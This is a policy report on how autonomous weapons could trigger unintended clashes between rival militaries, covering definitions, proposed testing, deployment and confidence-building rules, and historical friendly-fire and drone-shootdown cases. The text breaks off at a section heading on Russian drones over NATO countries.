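# Rules for fielding autonomous weapons so that rival militaries do not clash by accident

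## What are autonomous weapons, and what kinds of rules are proposed for them?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. A few such weapons have existed for decades, and the war in Ukraine has given militaries strong reasons to develop more. Many of these militaries also operate in contested areas such as the Taiwan Strait, where rival forces that are not at war work close together, often over disputed territory. A weapon that attacked the wrong target there could start a fight that no government had ordered.

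Officials and researchers have proposed rules to keep rival militaries from clashing by accident. Some set the tests and approvals a weapon must pass before it is fielded, meaning put into service with operating forces. Others limit what the weapon may do after deployment. Still others are agreements between adversaries about how their machines behave when they meet.

### Who picks the target

Governments have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons, so this section starts with the American one, from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (the US directive). The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, its categories depend mainly on the human operator's role rather than the weapon's sophistication, so a crude weapon can count as autonomous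 even when a more sophisticated one does not.

The Israeli Harpy is a good example of an autonomous weapon. It is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that waits over an area and then dives onto its target. Harpy searches for enemy radars and attacks those it detects. Its operators choose the area, but nobody chooses the particular radar. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* therefore counts it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Harpy could already operate this way in the early 1990s.

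An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a human watches and can stop. Aegis, an air-defense system on US Navy ships, and Patriot, which defends against aircraft and missiles from land, both work this way in their automatic modes. Each system picks out incoming objects that meet preset criteria and fires on them unless the crew intervenes. The crew can also choose to approve each shot. This may be why *Autonomy and International Stability*, a 2024 study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists both systems as "semi-autonomous."

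A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific group of targets that a human operator has selected. A homing missile is the usual example. The pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile steers itself the rest of the way. But the words "specific group" make the category broader than it seems. The Pentagon's examples of a group include a particular formation of enemy tanks. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at such a formation twenty minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft spotted it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks across the area, the Pentagon's directive leaves unclear whether a human has still selected the targets.

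A remotely piloted weapon is flown by a distant crew that decides on every attack. The best-known example is the American MQ-9 Reaper. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft harassed an MQ-9 over the Black Sea and collided with it, and the drone crashed in international waters. The MQ-9 and the Harpy are both uncrewed systems, meaning aircraft, vessels or vehicles with nobody aboard, whether or not a person controls them remotely.

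### A difference that outsiders cannot see

Autonomy depends mostly on software, so, as CNAS argues, an autonomous aircraft and a remotely piloted one are likely to be almost impossible to tell apart. Sailors who watch an unfamiliar drone approach their ship can see its position, its speed and perhaps its weapons, but not whether someone is flying it or what its programmers want it to do when another craft comes too close.

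A weapon's category depends on its orders as well as its software, because a military can choose to use less autonomy than the machine offers. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril. By some measures it could run a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it as a weapon that an operator only supervises. Yet in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator must make the final decision on whether to attack. The same drone can therefore be semi-autonomous or operator-supervised, depending on its standing orders.

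It is still disputed whether the Turkish Kargu-2 drone attacked autonomously in Libya. A 2021 United Nations report described its use there against supply convoys and retreating fighters, apparently without a data link between drone and operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator performs such strikes. The attack would have looked much the same whether or not an operator was in control.

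### Fielding at the end of 2026

All this makes autonomous weapons hard to count, and published estimates also use different standards. *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for CSIS, another Washington think tank, says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy. They mean a drone that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. They think Russia's V2U drone comes closest. But the paper later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, so the standard is evidently hard to apply consistently. The US directive's standard is much lower. It covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own, which Harpy already did.

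The most detailed recent evidence that weapons are choosing their own targets comes from Ukraine. On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target in such attacks, according to a New York Times investigation that Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) summarizes. They say the Russian military programs in a rough destination, such as a gas station, and on arrival the software recognizes objects such as propane tanks and steers the drone into one. They worked this out from unencrypted data on the chips of drones that had failed to explode. The investigators belong to one side of the war, and one could argue that a human had still picked the gas station. But if they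 are right, Russia has gone beyond the earlier practice of both armies, which had used AI only to hit a target that an operator had already chosen.

In June 2026, a report surfaced that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" had killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Nobody had confirmed this when Small Wars Journal published *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) in August.

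Militaries have clear incentives to make drones more autonomous. Drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS, and nearly all of them depend on a continuous link to an operator, which jamming, terrain or distance can cut. A single strike by a small piloted drone also takes three to six people. Software that can finish the attack alone would ease both problems. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but she thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them is plausible within a few years.

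The United States has no publicly reported offensive weapons of this kind in the field, though the Pentagon has not directly denied having any. It is organizing for them, however. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across all the services (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command needs legislation from Congress, but Vincent obtained an internal memo of November 30 that sets October 1, 2027 as the date for initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act in time. The Pentagon group that buys such systems began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million,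 and the request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion. Much of that money will presumably go to drones that people fly remotely, so we cannot tell from the budget or the command's name how many autonomous weapons to expect. But the difference is mostly software, so a large fleet of remotely flown drones could become a large fleet of autonomous weapons fairly quickly.

### Three ways a conflict can grow

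An unintended engagement is a use of force against something the operators did not intend to attack. Many such mistakes have no wider consequences, but some could lead to escalation. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a report from the American research organization RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. It distinguishes three mechanisms of escalation.

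Deliberate escalation happens when a state crosses such a threshold more or less on purpose. In the First World War, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare hoping to cripple the British war economy, although this risked provoking neutral countries into joining its enemies.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a planned action provokes a response that its planners did not foresee. In late 1950, American-led United Nations forces had expelled the North Korean invaders from South Korea and were advancing into the North. Washington dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Chinese leaders had signaled too subtly that they would enter the war, and they did not realize that the Americans had missed the message. China sent in its army, and two more years of fighting followed. Historians long thought that the approach to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, had triggered the decision,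 but later work in Chinese records suggests that the real threshold was the 38th parallel, far to the south. The threshold was hard to identify even in hindsight, so it is not surprising that generals missed it at the time.

Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody planned. On August 24, 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its long bombing campaign against British cities.

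These kinds of escalation need different remedies. A state can deter deliberate escalation by convincing its opponent that escalating is not worthwhile. Deterrence does not work in the inadvertent case, because the opponent does not notice that it has a choice to make. The RAND researchers write that such an adversary needs to be "enlightened" rather than frightened. Accidents usually begin at the front line, so preventing them requires reliable machines, careful procedures and competent operators. The rules proposed for autonomous weapons aim at inadvertent and accidental escalation and do little about the deliberate kind. CNAS doubts that any agreement would have saved the MQ-9 over the Black Sea, since a state that wants to break an agreement can do so.

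The three mechanisms overlap in real crises. Germany bombed London by mistake, and Britain chose to raid Berlin in response. A rule that prevents such a mistake removes the occasion for retaliation, but it can do little more. The RAND researchers also warn that measures against inadvertent escalation can signal a reluctance to fight, which may tempt an opponent to escalate on purpose.

### Confidence-building measures

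The proposed agreements between rivals are mostly confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of unwanted war without banning a weapon. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas 2022), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes them as voluntary and flexible. A state can adopt them alone or agree on them with one or more other states. The United States and the Soviet Union developed the practice during the Cold War. The term entered diplomatic language at the 1975 Helsinki conference, after which 35 states exchanged information about their military activities, gave notice of them and let others observe them. CNAS sorts the measures into four kinds, following the scholar Marie-France Desjardins. The examples here apply her scheme to uncrewed systems.

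- **Sharing information.** A navy might tell its rival what went wrong after an accident or near-accident with a drone.
- **Observers and inspections.** Inspectors might check by eye whether certain uncrewed craft carry weapons.
- **Rules of the road.** These are agreed rules for how rival ships, aircraft and vehicles behave when they meet. For uncrewed vessels they might include standard lights and warning signals.
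- **Limits on operations.** Two states might keep armed uncrewed systems out of a particular stretch of sea.

These rules differ from arms control in the usual sense, which bans a type of weapon or caps its numbers. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a ban. CNAS considers a ban unpromising, at least for air and sea. It argues that some weapons already in service come close to any plausible definition of an autonomous weapon. It also argues that in a war between the United States and China, each side would try to cut the other's communications, so both would need machines able to fight without them. This second argument is a forecast, and a supporter of a ban could reply that treaties exist to resist such pressure. Countries can adopt confidence-building measures without settling the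 dispute. Puscas notes that these measures cannot replace arms control treaties, and that they need not limit how a country develops its technology.

The law that protects civilians in war is also a separate matter. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. Suppose an autonomous patrol boat mistakes a maneuver by a rival's uncrewed boat for an attack and sinks it. Nobody dies and no civilian was in danger, but the rival may feel bound to respond. By contrast, the drone in Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians, which raises hard questions under the law of war, but Russia and Ukraine were already fighting.

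### Three layers of rules

The proposals form three layers, according to when they apply and who has to agree.

Some rules require tests and approvals before a weapon is fielded. The military tests the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and senior officials decide whether it may enter service. The US directive is the main example. These rules aim to prevent accidental escalation by keeping unreliable weapons out of the field.

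During deployment, commanders can limit where a weapon operates, for how long and what it may attack, and they can require a person to watch it. They can also allow it to fire only after it has been fired on. Such limits restrict the damage from faults that testing missed. They can also reduce inadvertent escalation if they keep the weapon away from places where its mere presence would alarm a rival.

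The layer between rivals contains the confidence-building measures. Of the three layers, only this one gives the other side a way to interpret what it sees, so it bears most directly on inadvertent escalation. It also depends on checking whether another state keeps an agreement, and this is very difficult because software is not visible.

A state can adopt the rules on testing and deployment without any other state's agreement. The same limit on operations can be both a deployment rule and part of an agreement between rivals. A navy might keep its armed drones out of a strait under its own deployment rule, and if its rival promises to do the same, the two have a confidence-building measure. To make use of this overlap, CNAS recommends that the United States first declare a set of measures for uncrewed systems, alongside allies and with the right to suspend them at any time, and only then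 try to negotiate with China.

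## How could an autonomous weapon start a clash that nobody ordered?

An autonomous weapon can start a clash by malfunctioning, or even while working exactly as its designers intended. What happens next depends mostly on the other side's commanders, who must interpret what they have just seen and may have very little time.

### Conditions the designers did not expect

Software that recognizes targets increasingly relies on machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from many examples. Such a program can do very well in situations that resemble the examples and fail badly in others, a weakness engineers call brittleness. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, notes that militaries have few examples of some of the events that matter most, such as a nuclear attack. Horowitz and Scharre compare the problem to self-driving cars, which may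 be safer than human drivers in some situations but deadly in others that a person would handle easily.

In the best-known case of this kind, on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Soviet doctrine required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report the attack to his superiors. Petrov thought that a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction instead. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Scharre (2016) writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do." Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the original US directive on autonomous weapons.

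Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, describes a hypothetical version with conventional weapons. An air-defense system at a military base mistakes an unusual glare on the horizon for a missile attack. Eight seconds later it starts launching interceptors, so the crew has almost no time to think, compared with the minutes Petrov had to consider his five missiles. A neighboring state's early-warning systems detect the launches, and that state orders a counterattack.

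The harm a fault causes depends on how quickly somebody can stop the weapon. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system can do before a human corrects it. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can stop choosing targets after one mistake. An operator-supervised weapon keeps firing until the person watching notices the problem, understands it and intervenes. If nobody is watching, the weapon could go on attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type may share the flaw, and Scharre warns that many could fail at once.

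### Rules that no longer fit

A weapon can work properly but follow instructions that no longer suit the situation. On April 17, 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo, an American F-15E launched a missile at the coordinates of a reported Serbian radar. An officer aboard steered the missile using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer turned the missile into an empty field. A missile that just followed orders to hit those coordinates would have struck the church without malfunctioning.

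Contested areas are especially difficult because orders there are often vague on purpose, such as Horowitz and Scharre's example, "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war." A ship's captain can interpret that order, but a programmer has to turn it into a more precise rule. Imagine that a navy programs its patrol drones to fire on any armed craft that ignores two warnings and comes within 500 meters. One night a rival's armed boat loses power and drifts within that distance with its radio dead. A captain would probably notice that the boat was drifting and hold fire, but the drone would correctly follow its rule and shoot.

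The navy could add an exception for drifting boats, but its commanders cannot foresee every case that would need one. The 2021 CNAS paper argues that leaders who deploy autonomous systems in a crisis commit themselves in advance to actions they may not want when the moment comes.

Horowitz and Scharre also wrote that even the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance. This is no longer true in general, since current language models follow loosely worded instructions fairly well. But a small drone may not be able to run such a model without a data link. Commanders would also have to predict how the model would interpret "don't start a war" in a situation they had never discussed with anyone.

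### Machines that react to each other

A military can test its drones against its own software, but not against its rival's, which is secret. Two systems that each behave sensibly alone may therefore do something unexpected when they meet. Suppose one side's drone turns toward an unfamiliar drone to identify it. The second drone's software treats the turn as a possible attack and switches on a targeting radar. The first drone's rules classify this as a hostile act, so it fires. Neither side's rules seem reckless, and the whole sequence might take a few seconds.

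The usual analogy is the "flash crash" in the US stock market on May 6, 2010. Trading firms, like rival militaries, hide their algorithms from one another. That afternoon a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 stock index futures, contracts that rise and fall with the S&P 500 index. They were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price, so it sold faster when others traded more.

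High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts at first and then tried to sell them. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with, according to the official findings quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This trading raised the volume that set the pace of the selling program, although hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that the price of the futures fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. The panic spread to ordinary shares. Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told the Senate that the Dow Jones index lost 573 points in about five minutes and regained 543 in about a minute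 and a half (*Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, 2010). She had found no evidence of hacking or a mistyped order.

Scharre worries that a "flash war" could spiral out of control as the crash did. In some respects a war would be worse. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused futures trading for five seconds, and prices stabilized when trading resumed. Scharre points out that no outside authority can impose such a pause on two militaries. The exchanges also canceled the most extreme trades afterward, in 326 securities, but a missile strike on a ship can't be reversed.

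In other respects the analogy exaggerates the danger. According to Schapiro, investors made more than 17 million stock trades between 2 and 3 p.m. that day, and any of them could set off others in milliseconds. Armed drones meet far less often, have to move through air or water, and carry only a few missiles each. Researchers also disagree about what caused the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency traders made it worse but did not start it, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. The crash is therefore good evidence that fast automatic systems can amplify a disturbance before people can respond, but much weaker evidence that they would start one themselves.

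### Weapons that nobody can recall

Suppose a country launches loitering munitions that hunt for enemy radars, as the Harpy does, and that these can stay in the air for six hours. Two hours after the launch, the country and its enemy agree to a ceasefire. The commander wants to call the munitions back, but enemy jamming has cut the radio link. Two hours into the ceasefire, one of them finds a radar and destroys it. The commander's government knows that the order came before the ceasefire, but the other government sees only that the ceasefire has been broken.

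The jamming that makes militaries want autonomous weapons also blocks an order to stop. The danger then lasts until the weapon runs out of fuel, which may take hours for a small aircraft and much longer for craft at sea. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which is mainly about nuclear weapons, raises the possibility of uncrewed submarines that stay at sea for years.

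Human soldiers also break ceasefires, sometimes because the news has not reached them. But soldiers who have lost contact with headquarters may hear about it from someone else, or notice that everyone around them has stopped shooting. A munition that searches only for radar signals cannot learn of a ceasefire in either of these ways.

### Accidents that look deliberate

A government whose weapon has misfired can call its rival and explain, but a government that had attacked on purpose might say the same thing. In 1983, the Soviet Union could have used its hotline to Washington to ask whether the five missiles reported by its warning system were real. As Scharre points out, the answer would have been of little use, because the Americans would have denied a real attack too. A state could just as easily blame a deliberate attack on a software failure. That excuse may even be more believable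 than older ones, which makes it more tempting to a state that wants to attack and avoid the blame.

The United States and China would have particular trouble with this. According to the 2024 CNAS study, an incident between them would likely happen close to China, in waters or airspace that Beijing considers its own and Washington considers international. Each side would therefore believe that the other had no right to object to its presence. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow had military communication links that helped in a crisis. The study found that Washington and Beijing were not using similar links, despite more frequent close encounters, though there had been some progress at the highest levels by then. It also found that China seemed to treat such contact as a reward for less hostile American behavior.

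The ambiguity could also help to prevent a war. A government that does not want to retaliate can choose to accept that the attack was an accident and tell its public so. This is easier if the attack hit another drone and nobody died. But the government needs time to make that choice and has to believe that waiting is safe.

### What turns an incident into a war

Most incidents do not lead to war. CNAS acknowledges that few major wars have started with an accident, although there have been close calls, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. Puscas adds that when tensions were very high, leaders usually looked for a way out. An accident is more dangerous when leaders think they will lose if they wait, or when events move too fast for them to decide.

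Missile warfare at sea creates the first kind of pressure. CNAS argues that the side that first attacks effectively tends to win. Between navies with similar technology and training, the larger one nearly always wins, but a surprise salvo can change which one is larger. If a fleet of eight ships fires first on a fleet of ten and disables four, it leads eight to six before its opponent has fired. Surprise also matters on land, because China's missiles would do the most damage if they caught American aircraft on the ground and ships in port, before the Americans had dispersed them. Both sides know this, so even a government that does not want a war has a reason to strike early if it believes one is coming.

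Nuclear strategists call a situation stable when neither side feels this pressure, even during a crisis. In an unstable one, a single mistaken shot matters much more. A commander who sees a rival's drone boat fire on a friendly ship may reasonably wonder whether more missiles are coming. If they are, and the fleet holds its fire for ten minutes to find out, it may no longer have enough ships to win.

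Speed is the other source of pressure. Some Chinese military thinkers write of a battlefield "singularity," a point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to follow. Some Americans call a similar idea "hyperwar." John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, explain in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that hyperwar involves more than autonomous weapons. Much of the speed would come from AI that analyzes intelligence and helps commanders decide. Militaries might accept combat at this speed even if they disliked it. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors let machines make decisions that were faster but worse than human ones.

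In a war fought at machine speed, Puscas writes, the fighting could outpace efforts to calm it down. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the organization 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025, Scharre asked how anyone would end such a war, and he does not think there is a good answer yet. He expects the shift to this kind of combat to take decades. So far, it exists mainly in narrow areas such as defending ships against incoming missiles, and even there militaries have rarely used the automatic modes in battle. In Ukraine, drones seem to have made the front lines more static, because each side can see the other gathering forces for an assault.

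Hyperwar is therefore a forecast and could be wrong, but a much smaller change would be enough to cause trouble. Ships still take hours or days to cross an ocean, so leaders would usually have time to decide whether to send reinforcements, but they might not have time to stop the first exchange of fire between forces already in the area. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also cites psychology research that found people rely more on quick, intuitive judgments under time pressure. If leaders fear that they could lose a fast conventional war before they have thought it through, they may give local commanders permission to act without them.

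### An invented example

Even a very reliable weapon will eventually make a mistake if it has enough opportunities. The numbers here are invented to illustrate this, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that armed drones from two rival navies come close to each other 5,000 times a year, and that one encounter in 10,000 ends in a mistaken shot. The drones then behave correctly 99.99 percent of the time. The chance of a full year without a mistaken shot is 0.9999 to the power 5,000, or about 61 percent. The chance of at least one is therefore

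1 − 0.9999^5,000 ≈ 0.39

or 39 percent. Over five years it rises to about 92 percent.

A mistaken shot becomes an exchange of fire only if the other side shoots back. If the chance of that is *r*, the yearly chance of at least one exchange is 1 − (1 − *r*/10,000)^5,000. This yearly chance depends heavily on who decides whether to shoot back.

| How the other side responds | Chance that it shoots back | At least one exchange in a year | At least one exchange in five years |
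|---|---|---|---|
| Its weapons answer automatically | 100% | 39% | 92% |
| A crew decides, and fires half the time | 50% | 22% | 71% |
| A crew decides, and seldom fires | 10% | 5% | 22% |

*r* also affects how long the shooting lasts. If every shot has the same chance *r* of drawing a reply, the average number of shots is 1/(1 − *r*). That is about 1.1 shots when *r* is 10 percent, 2 when it is 50 percent and 10 when it is 90 percent. If both sides always reply, the firing stops only when somebody intervenes or the ammunition runs out.

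This complicates a shoot-second rule, under which an autonomous weapon fires only after being fired upon. Such a rule should make first shots rarer, but if the weapon shoots back automatically, every mistaken shot that still occurs will lead to an exchange of fire.

The calculation assumes that errors in different encounters are independent. Real errors would probably come in clusters, because drones of the same type run the same software and may all fail in the same unusual weather. For a given average error rate, clustering raises both the chance of a year with no mistaken shots and the chance that several drones fire by mistake in the same week. A rival would find it much harder to believe that several such shots were an accident.

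### Would human crews do better?

An autonomous weapon that misfires once in 10,000 encounters may still be safer than the people it replaces. Human crews get tired, misread their instruments and panic. The crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and humans approved the shots when Patriot batteries hit friendly aircraft in 2003. The 2024 CNAS study notes that human error is the most common cause of collisions at sea, which autonomous navigation might reduce. Sailors who think a missile is about to kill them also have a strong reason to fire first, but a drone has no crew to protect, so a navy can program it to wait and accept the risk of losing it.

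But a navy can also program its drones to be aggressive, and their lack of fear then becomes a problem. In computer strategy games and simulated dogfights, AI systems have been willing to take risks that humans avoid. Puscas suggests that the human dislike of losses may have helped keep past crises from getting worse.

Disobedience can start a clash or prevent one. National leaders have imperfect control over their forces, so an angry or overconfident local commander can start a fight that those leaders wanted to avoid. A properly working machine would not do this, but it also would not depart from its instructions because they made no sense in the circumstances, as Petrov did.

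*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives another reason for optimism. Militaries want weapons that work and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, so both should be careful about what they automate. This argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, where a mistake would be catastrophic. It is weaker for a cheap patrol drone, especially if a military is under pressure to field it before a rival does. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre also says AI could help countries watch each other more closely and so make surprise attacks harder, as American intelligence did when it exposed Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine. That would reduce the advantage of striking first, at least where the attacker has to gather its forces in the open.

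To settle the matter, researchers would need to know how often human crews and autonomous weapons misfire in similar encounters, and how rivals respond in each case. Very little such evidence exists. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper published by the US Air Force's Air University, acknowledges the concern that analysts may mistake projections for data because autonomous weapons have so little history in crises, but replies that defense planners have always had to predict from limited evidence. That is a fair reason to study the danger now, but we still don't know whether *r* is closer to 10 percent or to 100.

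## What do past accidents and war games show about the danger?

No publicly known clash between rival militaries has started with an autonomous weapon, so the evidence comes from related cases. Air-defense crews have shot down the wrong aircraft, rivals have destroyed each other's drones, and researchers have run war games with people and with AI systems. These cases show that automated weapons make deadly mistakes, and that governments have usually been restrained after losing only a machine. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen if an autonomous weapon killed a rival's sailors or pilots.

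### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait early on March 23, 2003. Patriot's software classified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, according to the British accident summary quoted by The Register (2004). These missiles home in on radar signals, so the Patriot crew had reason to think they were under attack.

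A Patriot crew sees aircraft only as icons on a screen, which show the computers' conclusions, as MIT Technology Review explains. The system also sends a coded signal to check whether an approaching aircraft is friendly, and the Tornado did not give a valid reply. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both men aboard the Tornado died. The crew acted in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules of engagement, according to a US Central Command statement in Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, which blamed the Tornado's transponder. British investigators thought the software would probably have reclassified the plane if the crew had waited, because its course was changing.

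Ten days later, on April 2, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier. This time the system had classified the plane as a ballistic missile. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes the pilot, 30-year-old Lieutenant Nathan White, as the only Navy pilot lost in combat in Iraq. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he took for an enemy missile site, but nobody was hurt.

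Patriot crews had been taught to trust the software. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, which would make sense under a heavy missile attack. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied." The crews also had little other information, because links between air-defense units were so poor that a battery could be "very much alone," as the board put it.

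The heavy missile attack never came. In 30 days the Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even very accurate software will produce a lot of false alarms. Suppose that it mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. The expected number of false alarms is then 41,000 × 0.0001, or about four, alongside nine real missiles. The share of alarms that are false is

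4.1 / (4.1 + 9) ≈ 0.31

or nearly a third, although the software is right about 99.99 percent of friendly flights. The error rate is invented, but the real outcome was not very different, since two of the eleven targets that the board describes were friendly aircraft. In a contested area in peacetime the problem is worse. If nobody is attacking, every alarm is false.

The board still judged Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success," because it stopped at least eight of the nine missiles and probably all nine. It recommended repairing the friend-or-foe system, which had already performed poorly in many exercises, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also wanted air-defense units to share information better and operators to have more control over the system, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. More human control would have helped in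 the case of the stray Tornado, but it might slow the crew down in the kind of mass attack that Patriot's designers had in mind.

### When people misread a working system

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The crew mistook the plane for an F-14 fighter, and as it approached, sailors reported that it was descending toward the ship. The captain fired two missiles about seven minutes after takeoff.

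The ship's Aegis system had recorded the airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification signal. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked properly and that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had unconsciously distorted its data. The system's design may have contributed, because the large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and sailors had to work it out by comparing altitude readings.

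An autonomous weapon that relied on the same data might have held fire. This is the best case for the view that machines could be safer than people, but it is only one case, and Patriot's data were wrong in 2003. A rule that requires human approval helps when the software is wrong, but only if the person can check its conclusion independently. It does not prevent the person's own mistakes.

Human judgment seems to have failed again during the war with Iran in 2026. On March 2, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. U.S. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defenses and reported that all six crew members ejected safely. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays later reports that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired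 the missiles while responding to Iranian drones. American officials had not publicly confirmed this.

None of these mistakes widened a war. Britain and Kuwait are American allies, so neither they nor the United States had any reason to suspect a deliberate attack. In 1988, however, Iran's leaders said that the Americans had destroyed the airliner on purpose, and some feared that the United States was about to enter the Iran-Iraq War on Iraq's side. Yet Iran, exhausted after eight years of fighting, did not openly retaliate, and about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq. A stronger country that drew the same conclusion might have retaliated.

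### Rivals that shot down drones

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. In November, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) opens with these two cases to argue that losing a drone is less likely to lead to escalation than losing an aircraft with people aboard. The comparison is suggestive, but Russia may also have reacted more strongly to the loss of the jet because it was more valuable and was the second aircraft lost in a short time.

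A much more dangerous case came on June 20, 2019, when Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, while the United States said it had been over international waters. Relations were already tense. President Trump approved airstrikes on Iranian targets, then canceled them shortly before they were due to start. He wrote that the strikes would have killed about 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of a drone. "We had nobody in the drone," he said. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

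This case supports Lin-Greenberg's argument, but the United States had still prepared a strike that would have killed people in response to the loss of a drone, and it was stopped because one man changed his mind. The World (2022) concludes that the June 2019 shootdown did not begin a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. That is plausible, but we cannot know what would have happened if a pilot had been aboard. In 1969, North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed 31 people. The United States sent a large force to the area but did not attack, so even the loss of a crew does not always lead to strikes.

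The collision over the Black Sea on March 14, 2023 ended more quietly. Two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 and dumped fuel on it, and one struck its propeller. The drone's operators brought it down in the sea. Russia denied that its jets had touched the drone and said it had lost control after a sharp maneuver. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador and published video from the drone's camera. The two countries' defense ministers spoke by telephone the next day, and American surveillance flights continued. The video let Washington support its account without using force. An uncrewed craft may therefore leave better evidence than a frightened crew would, at least if it transmits its recordings before it crashes.

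### Russian drones over NATO countries

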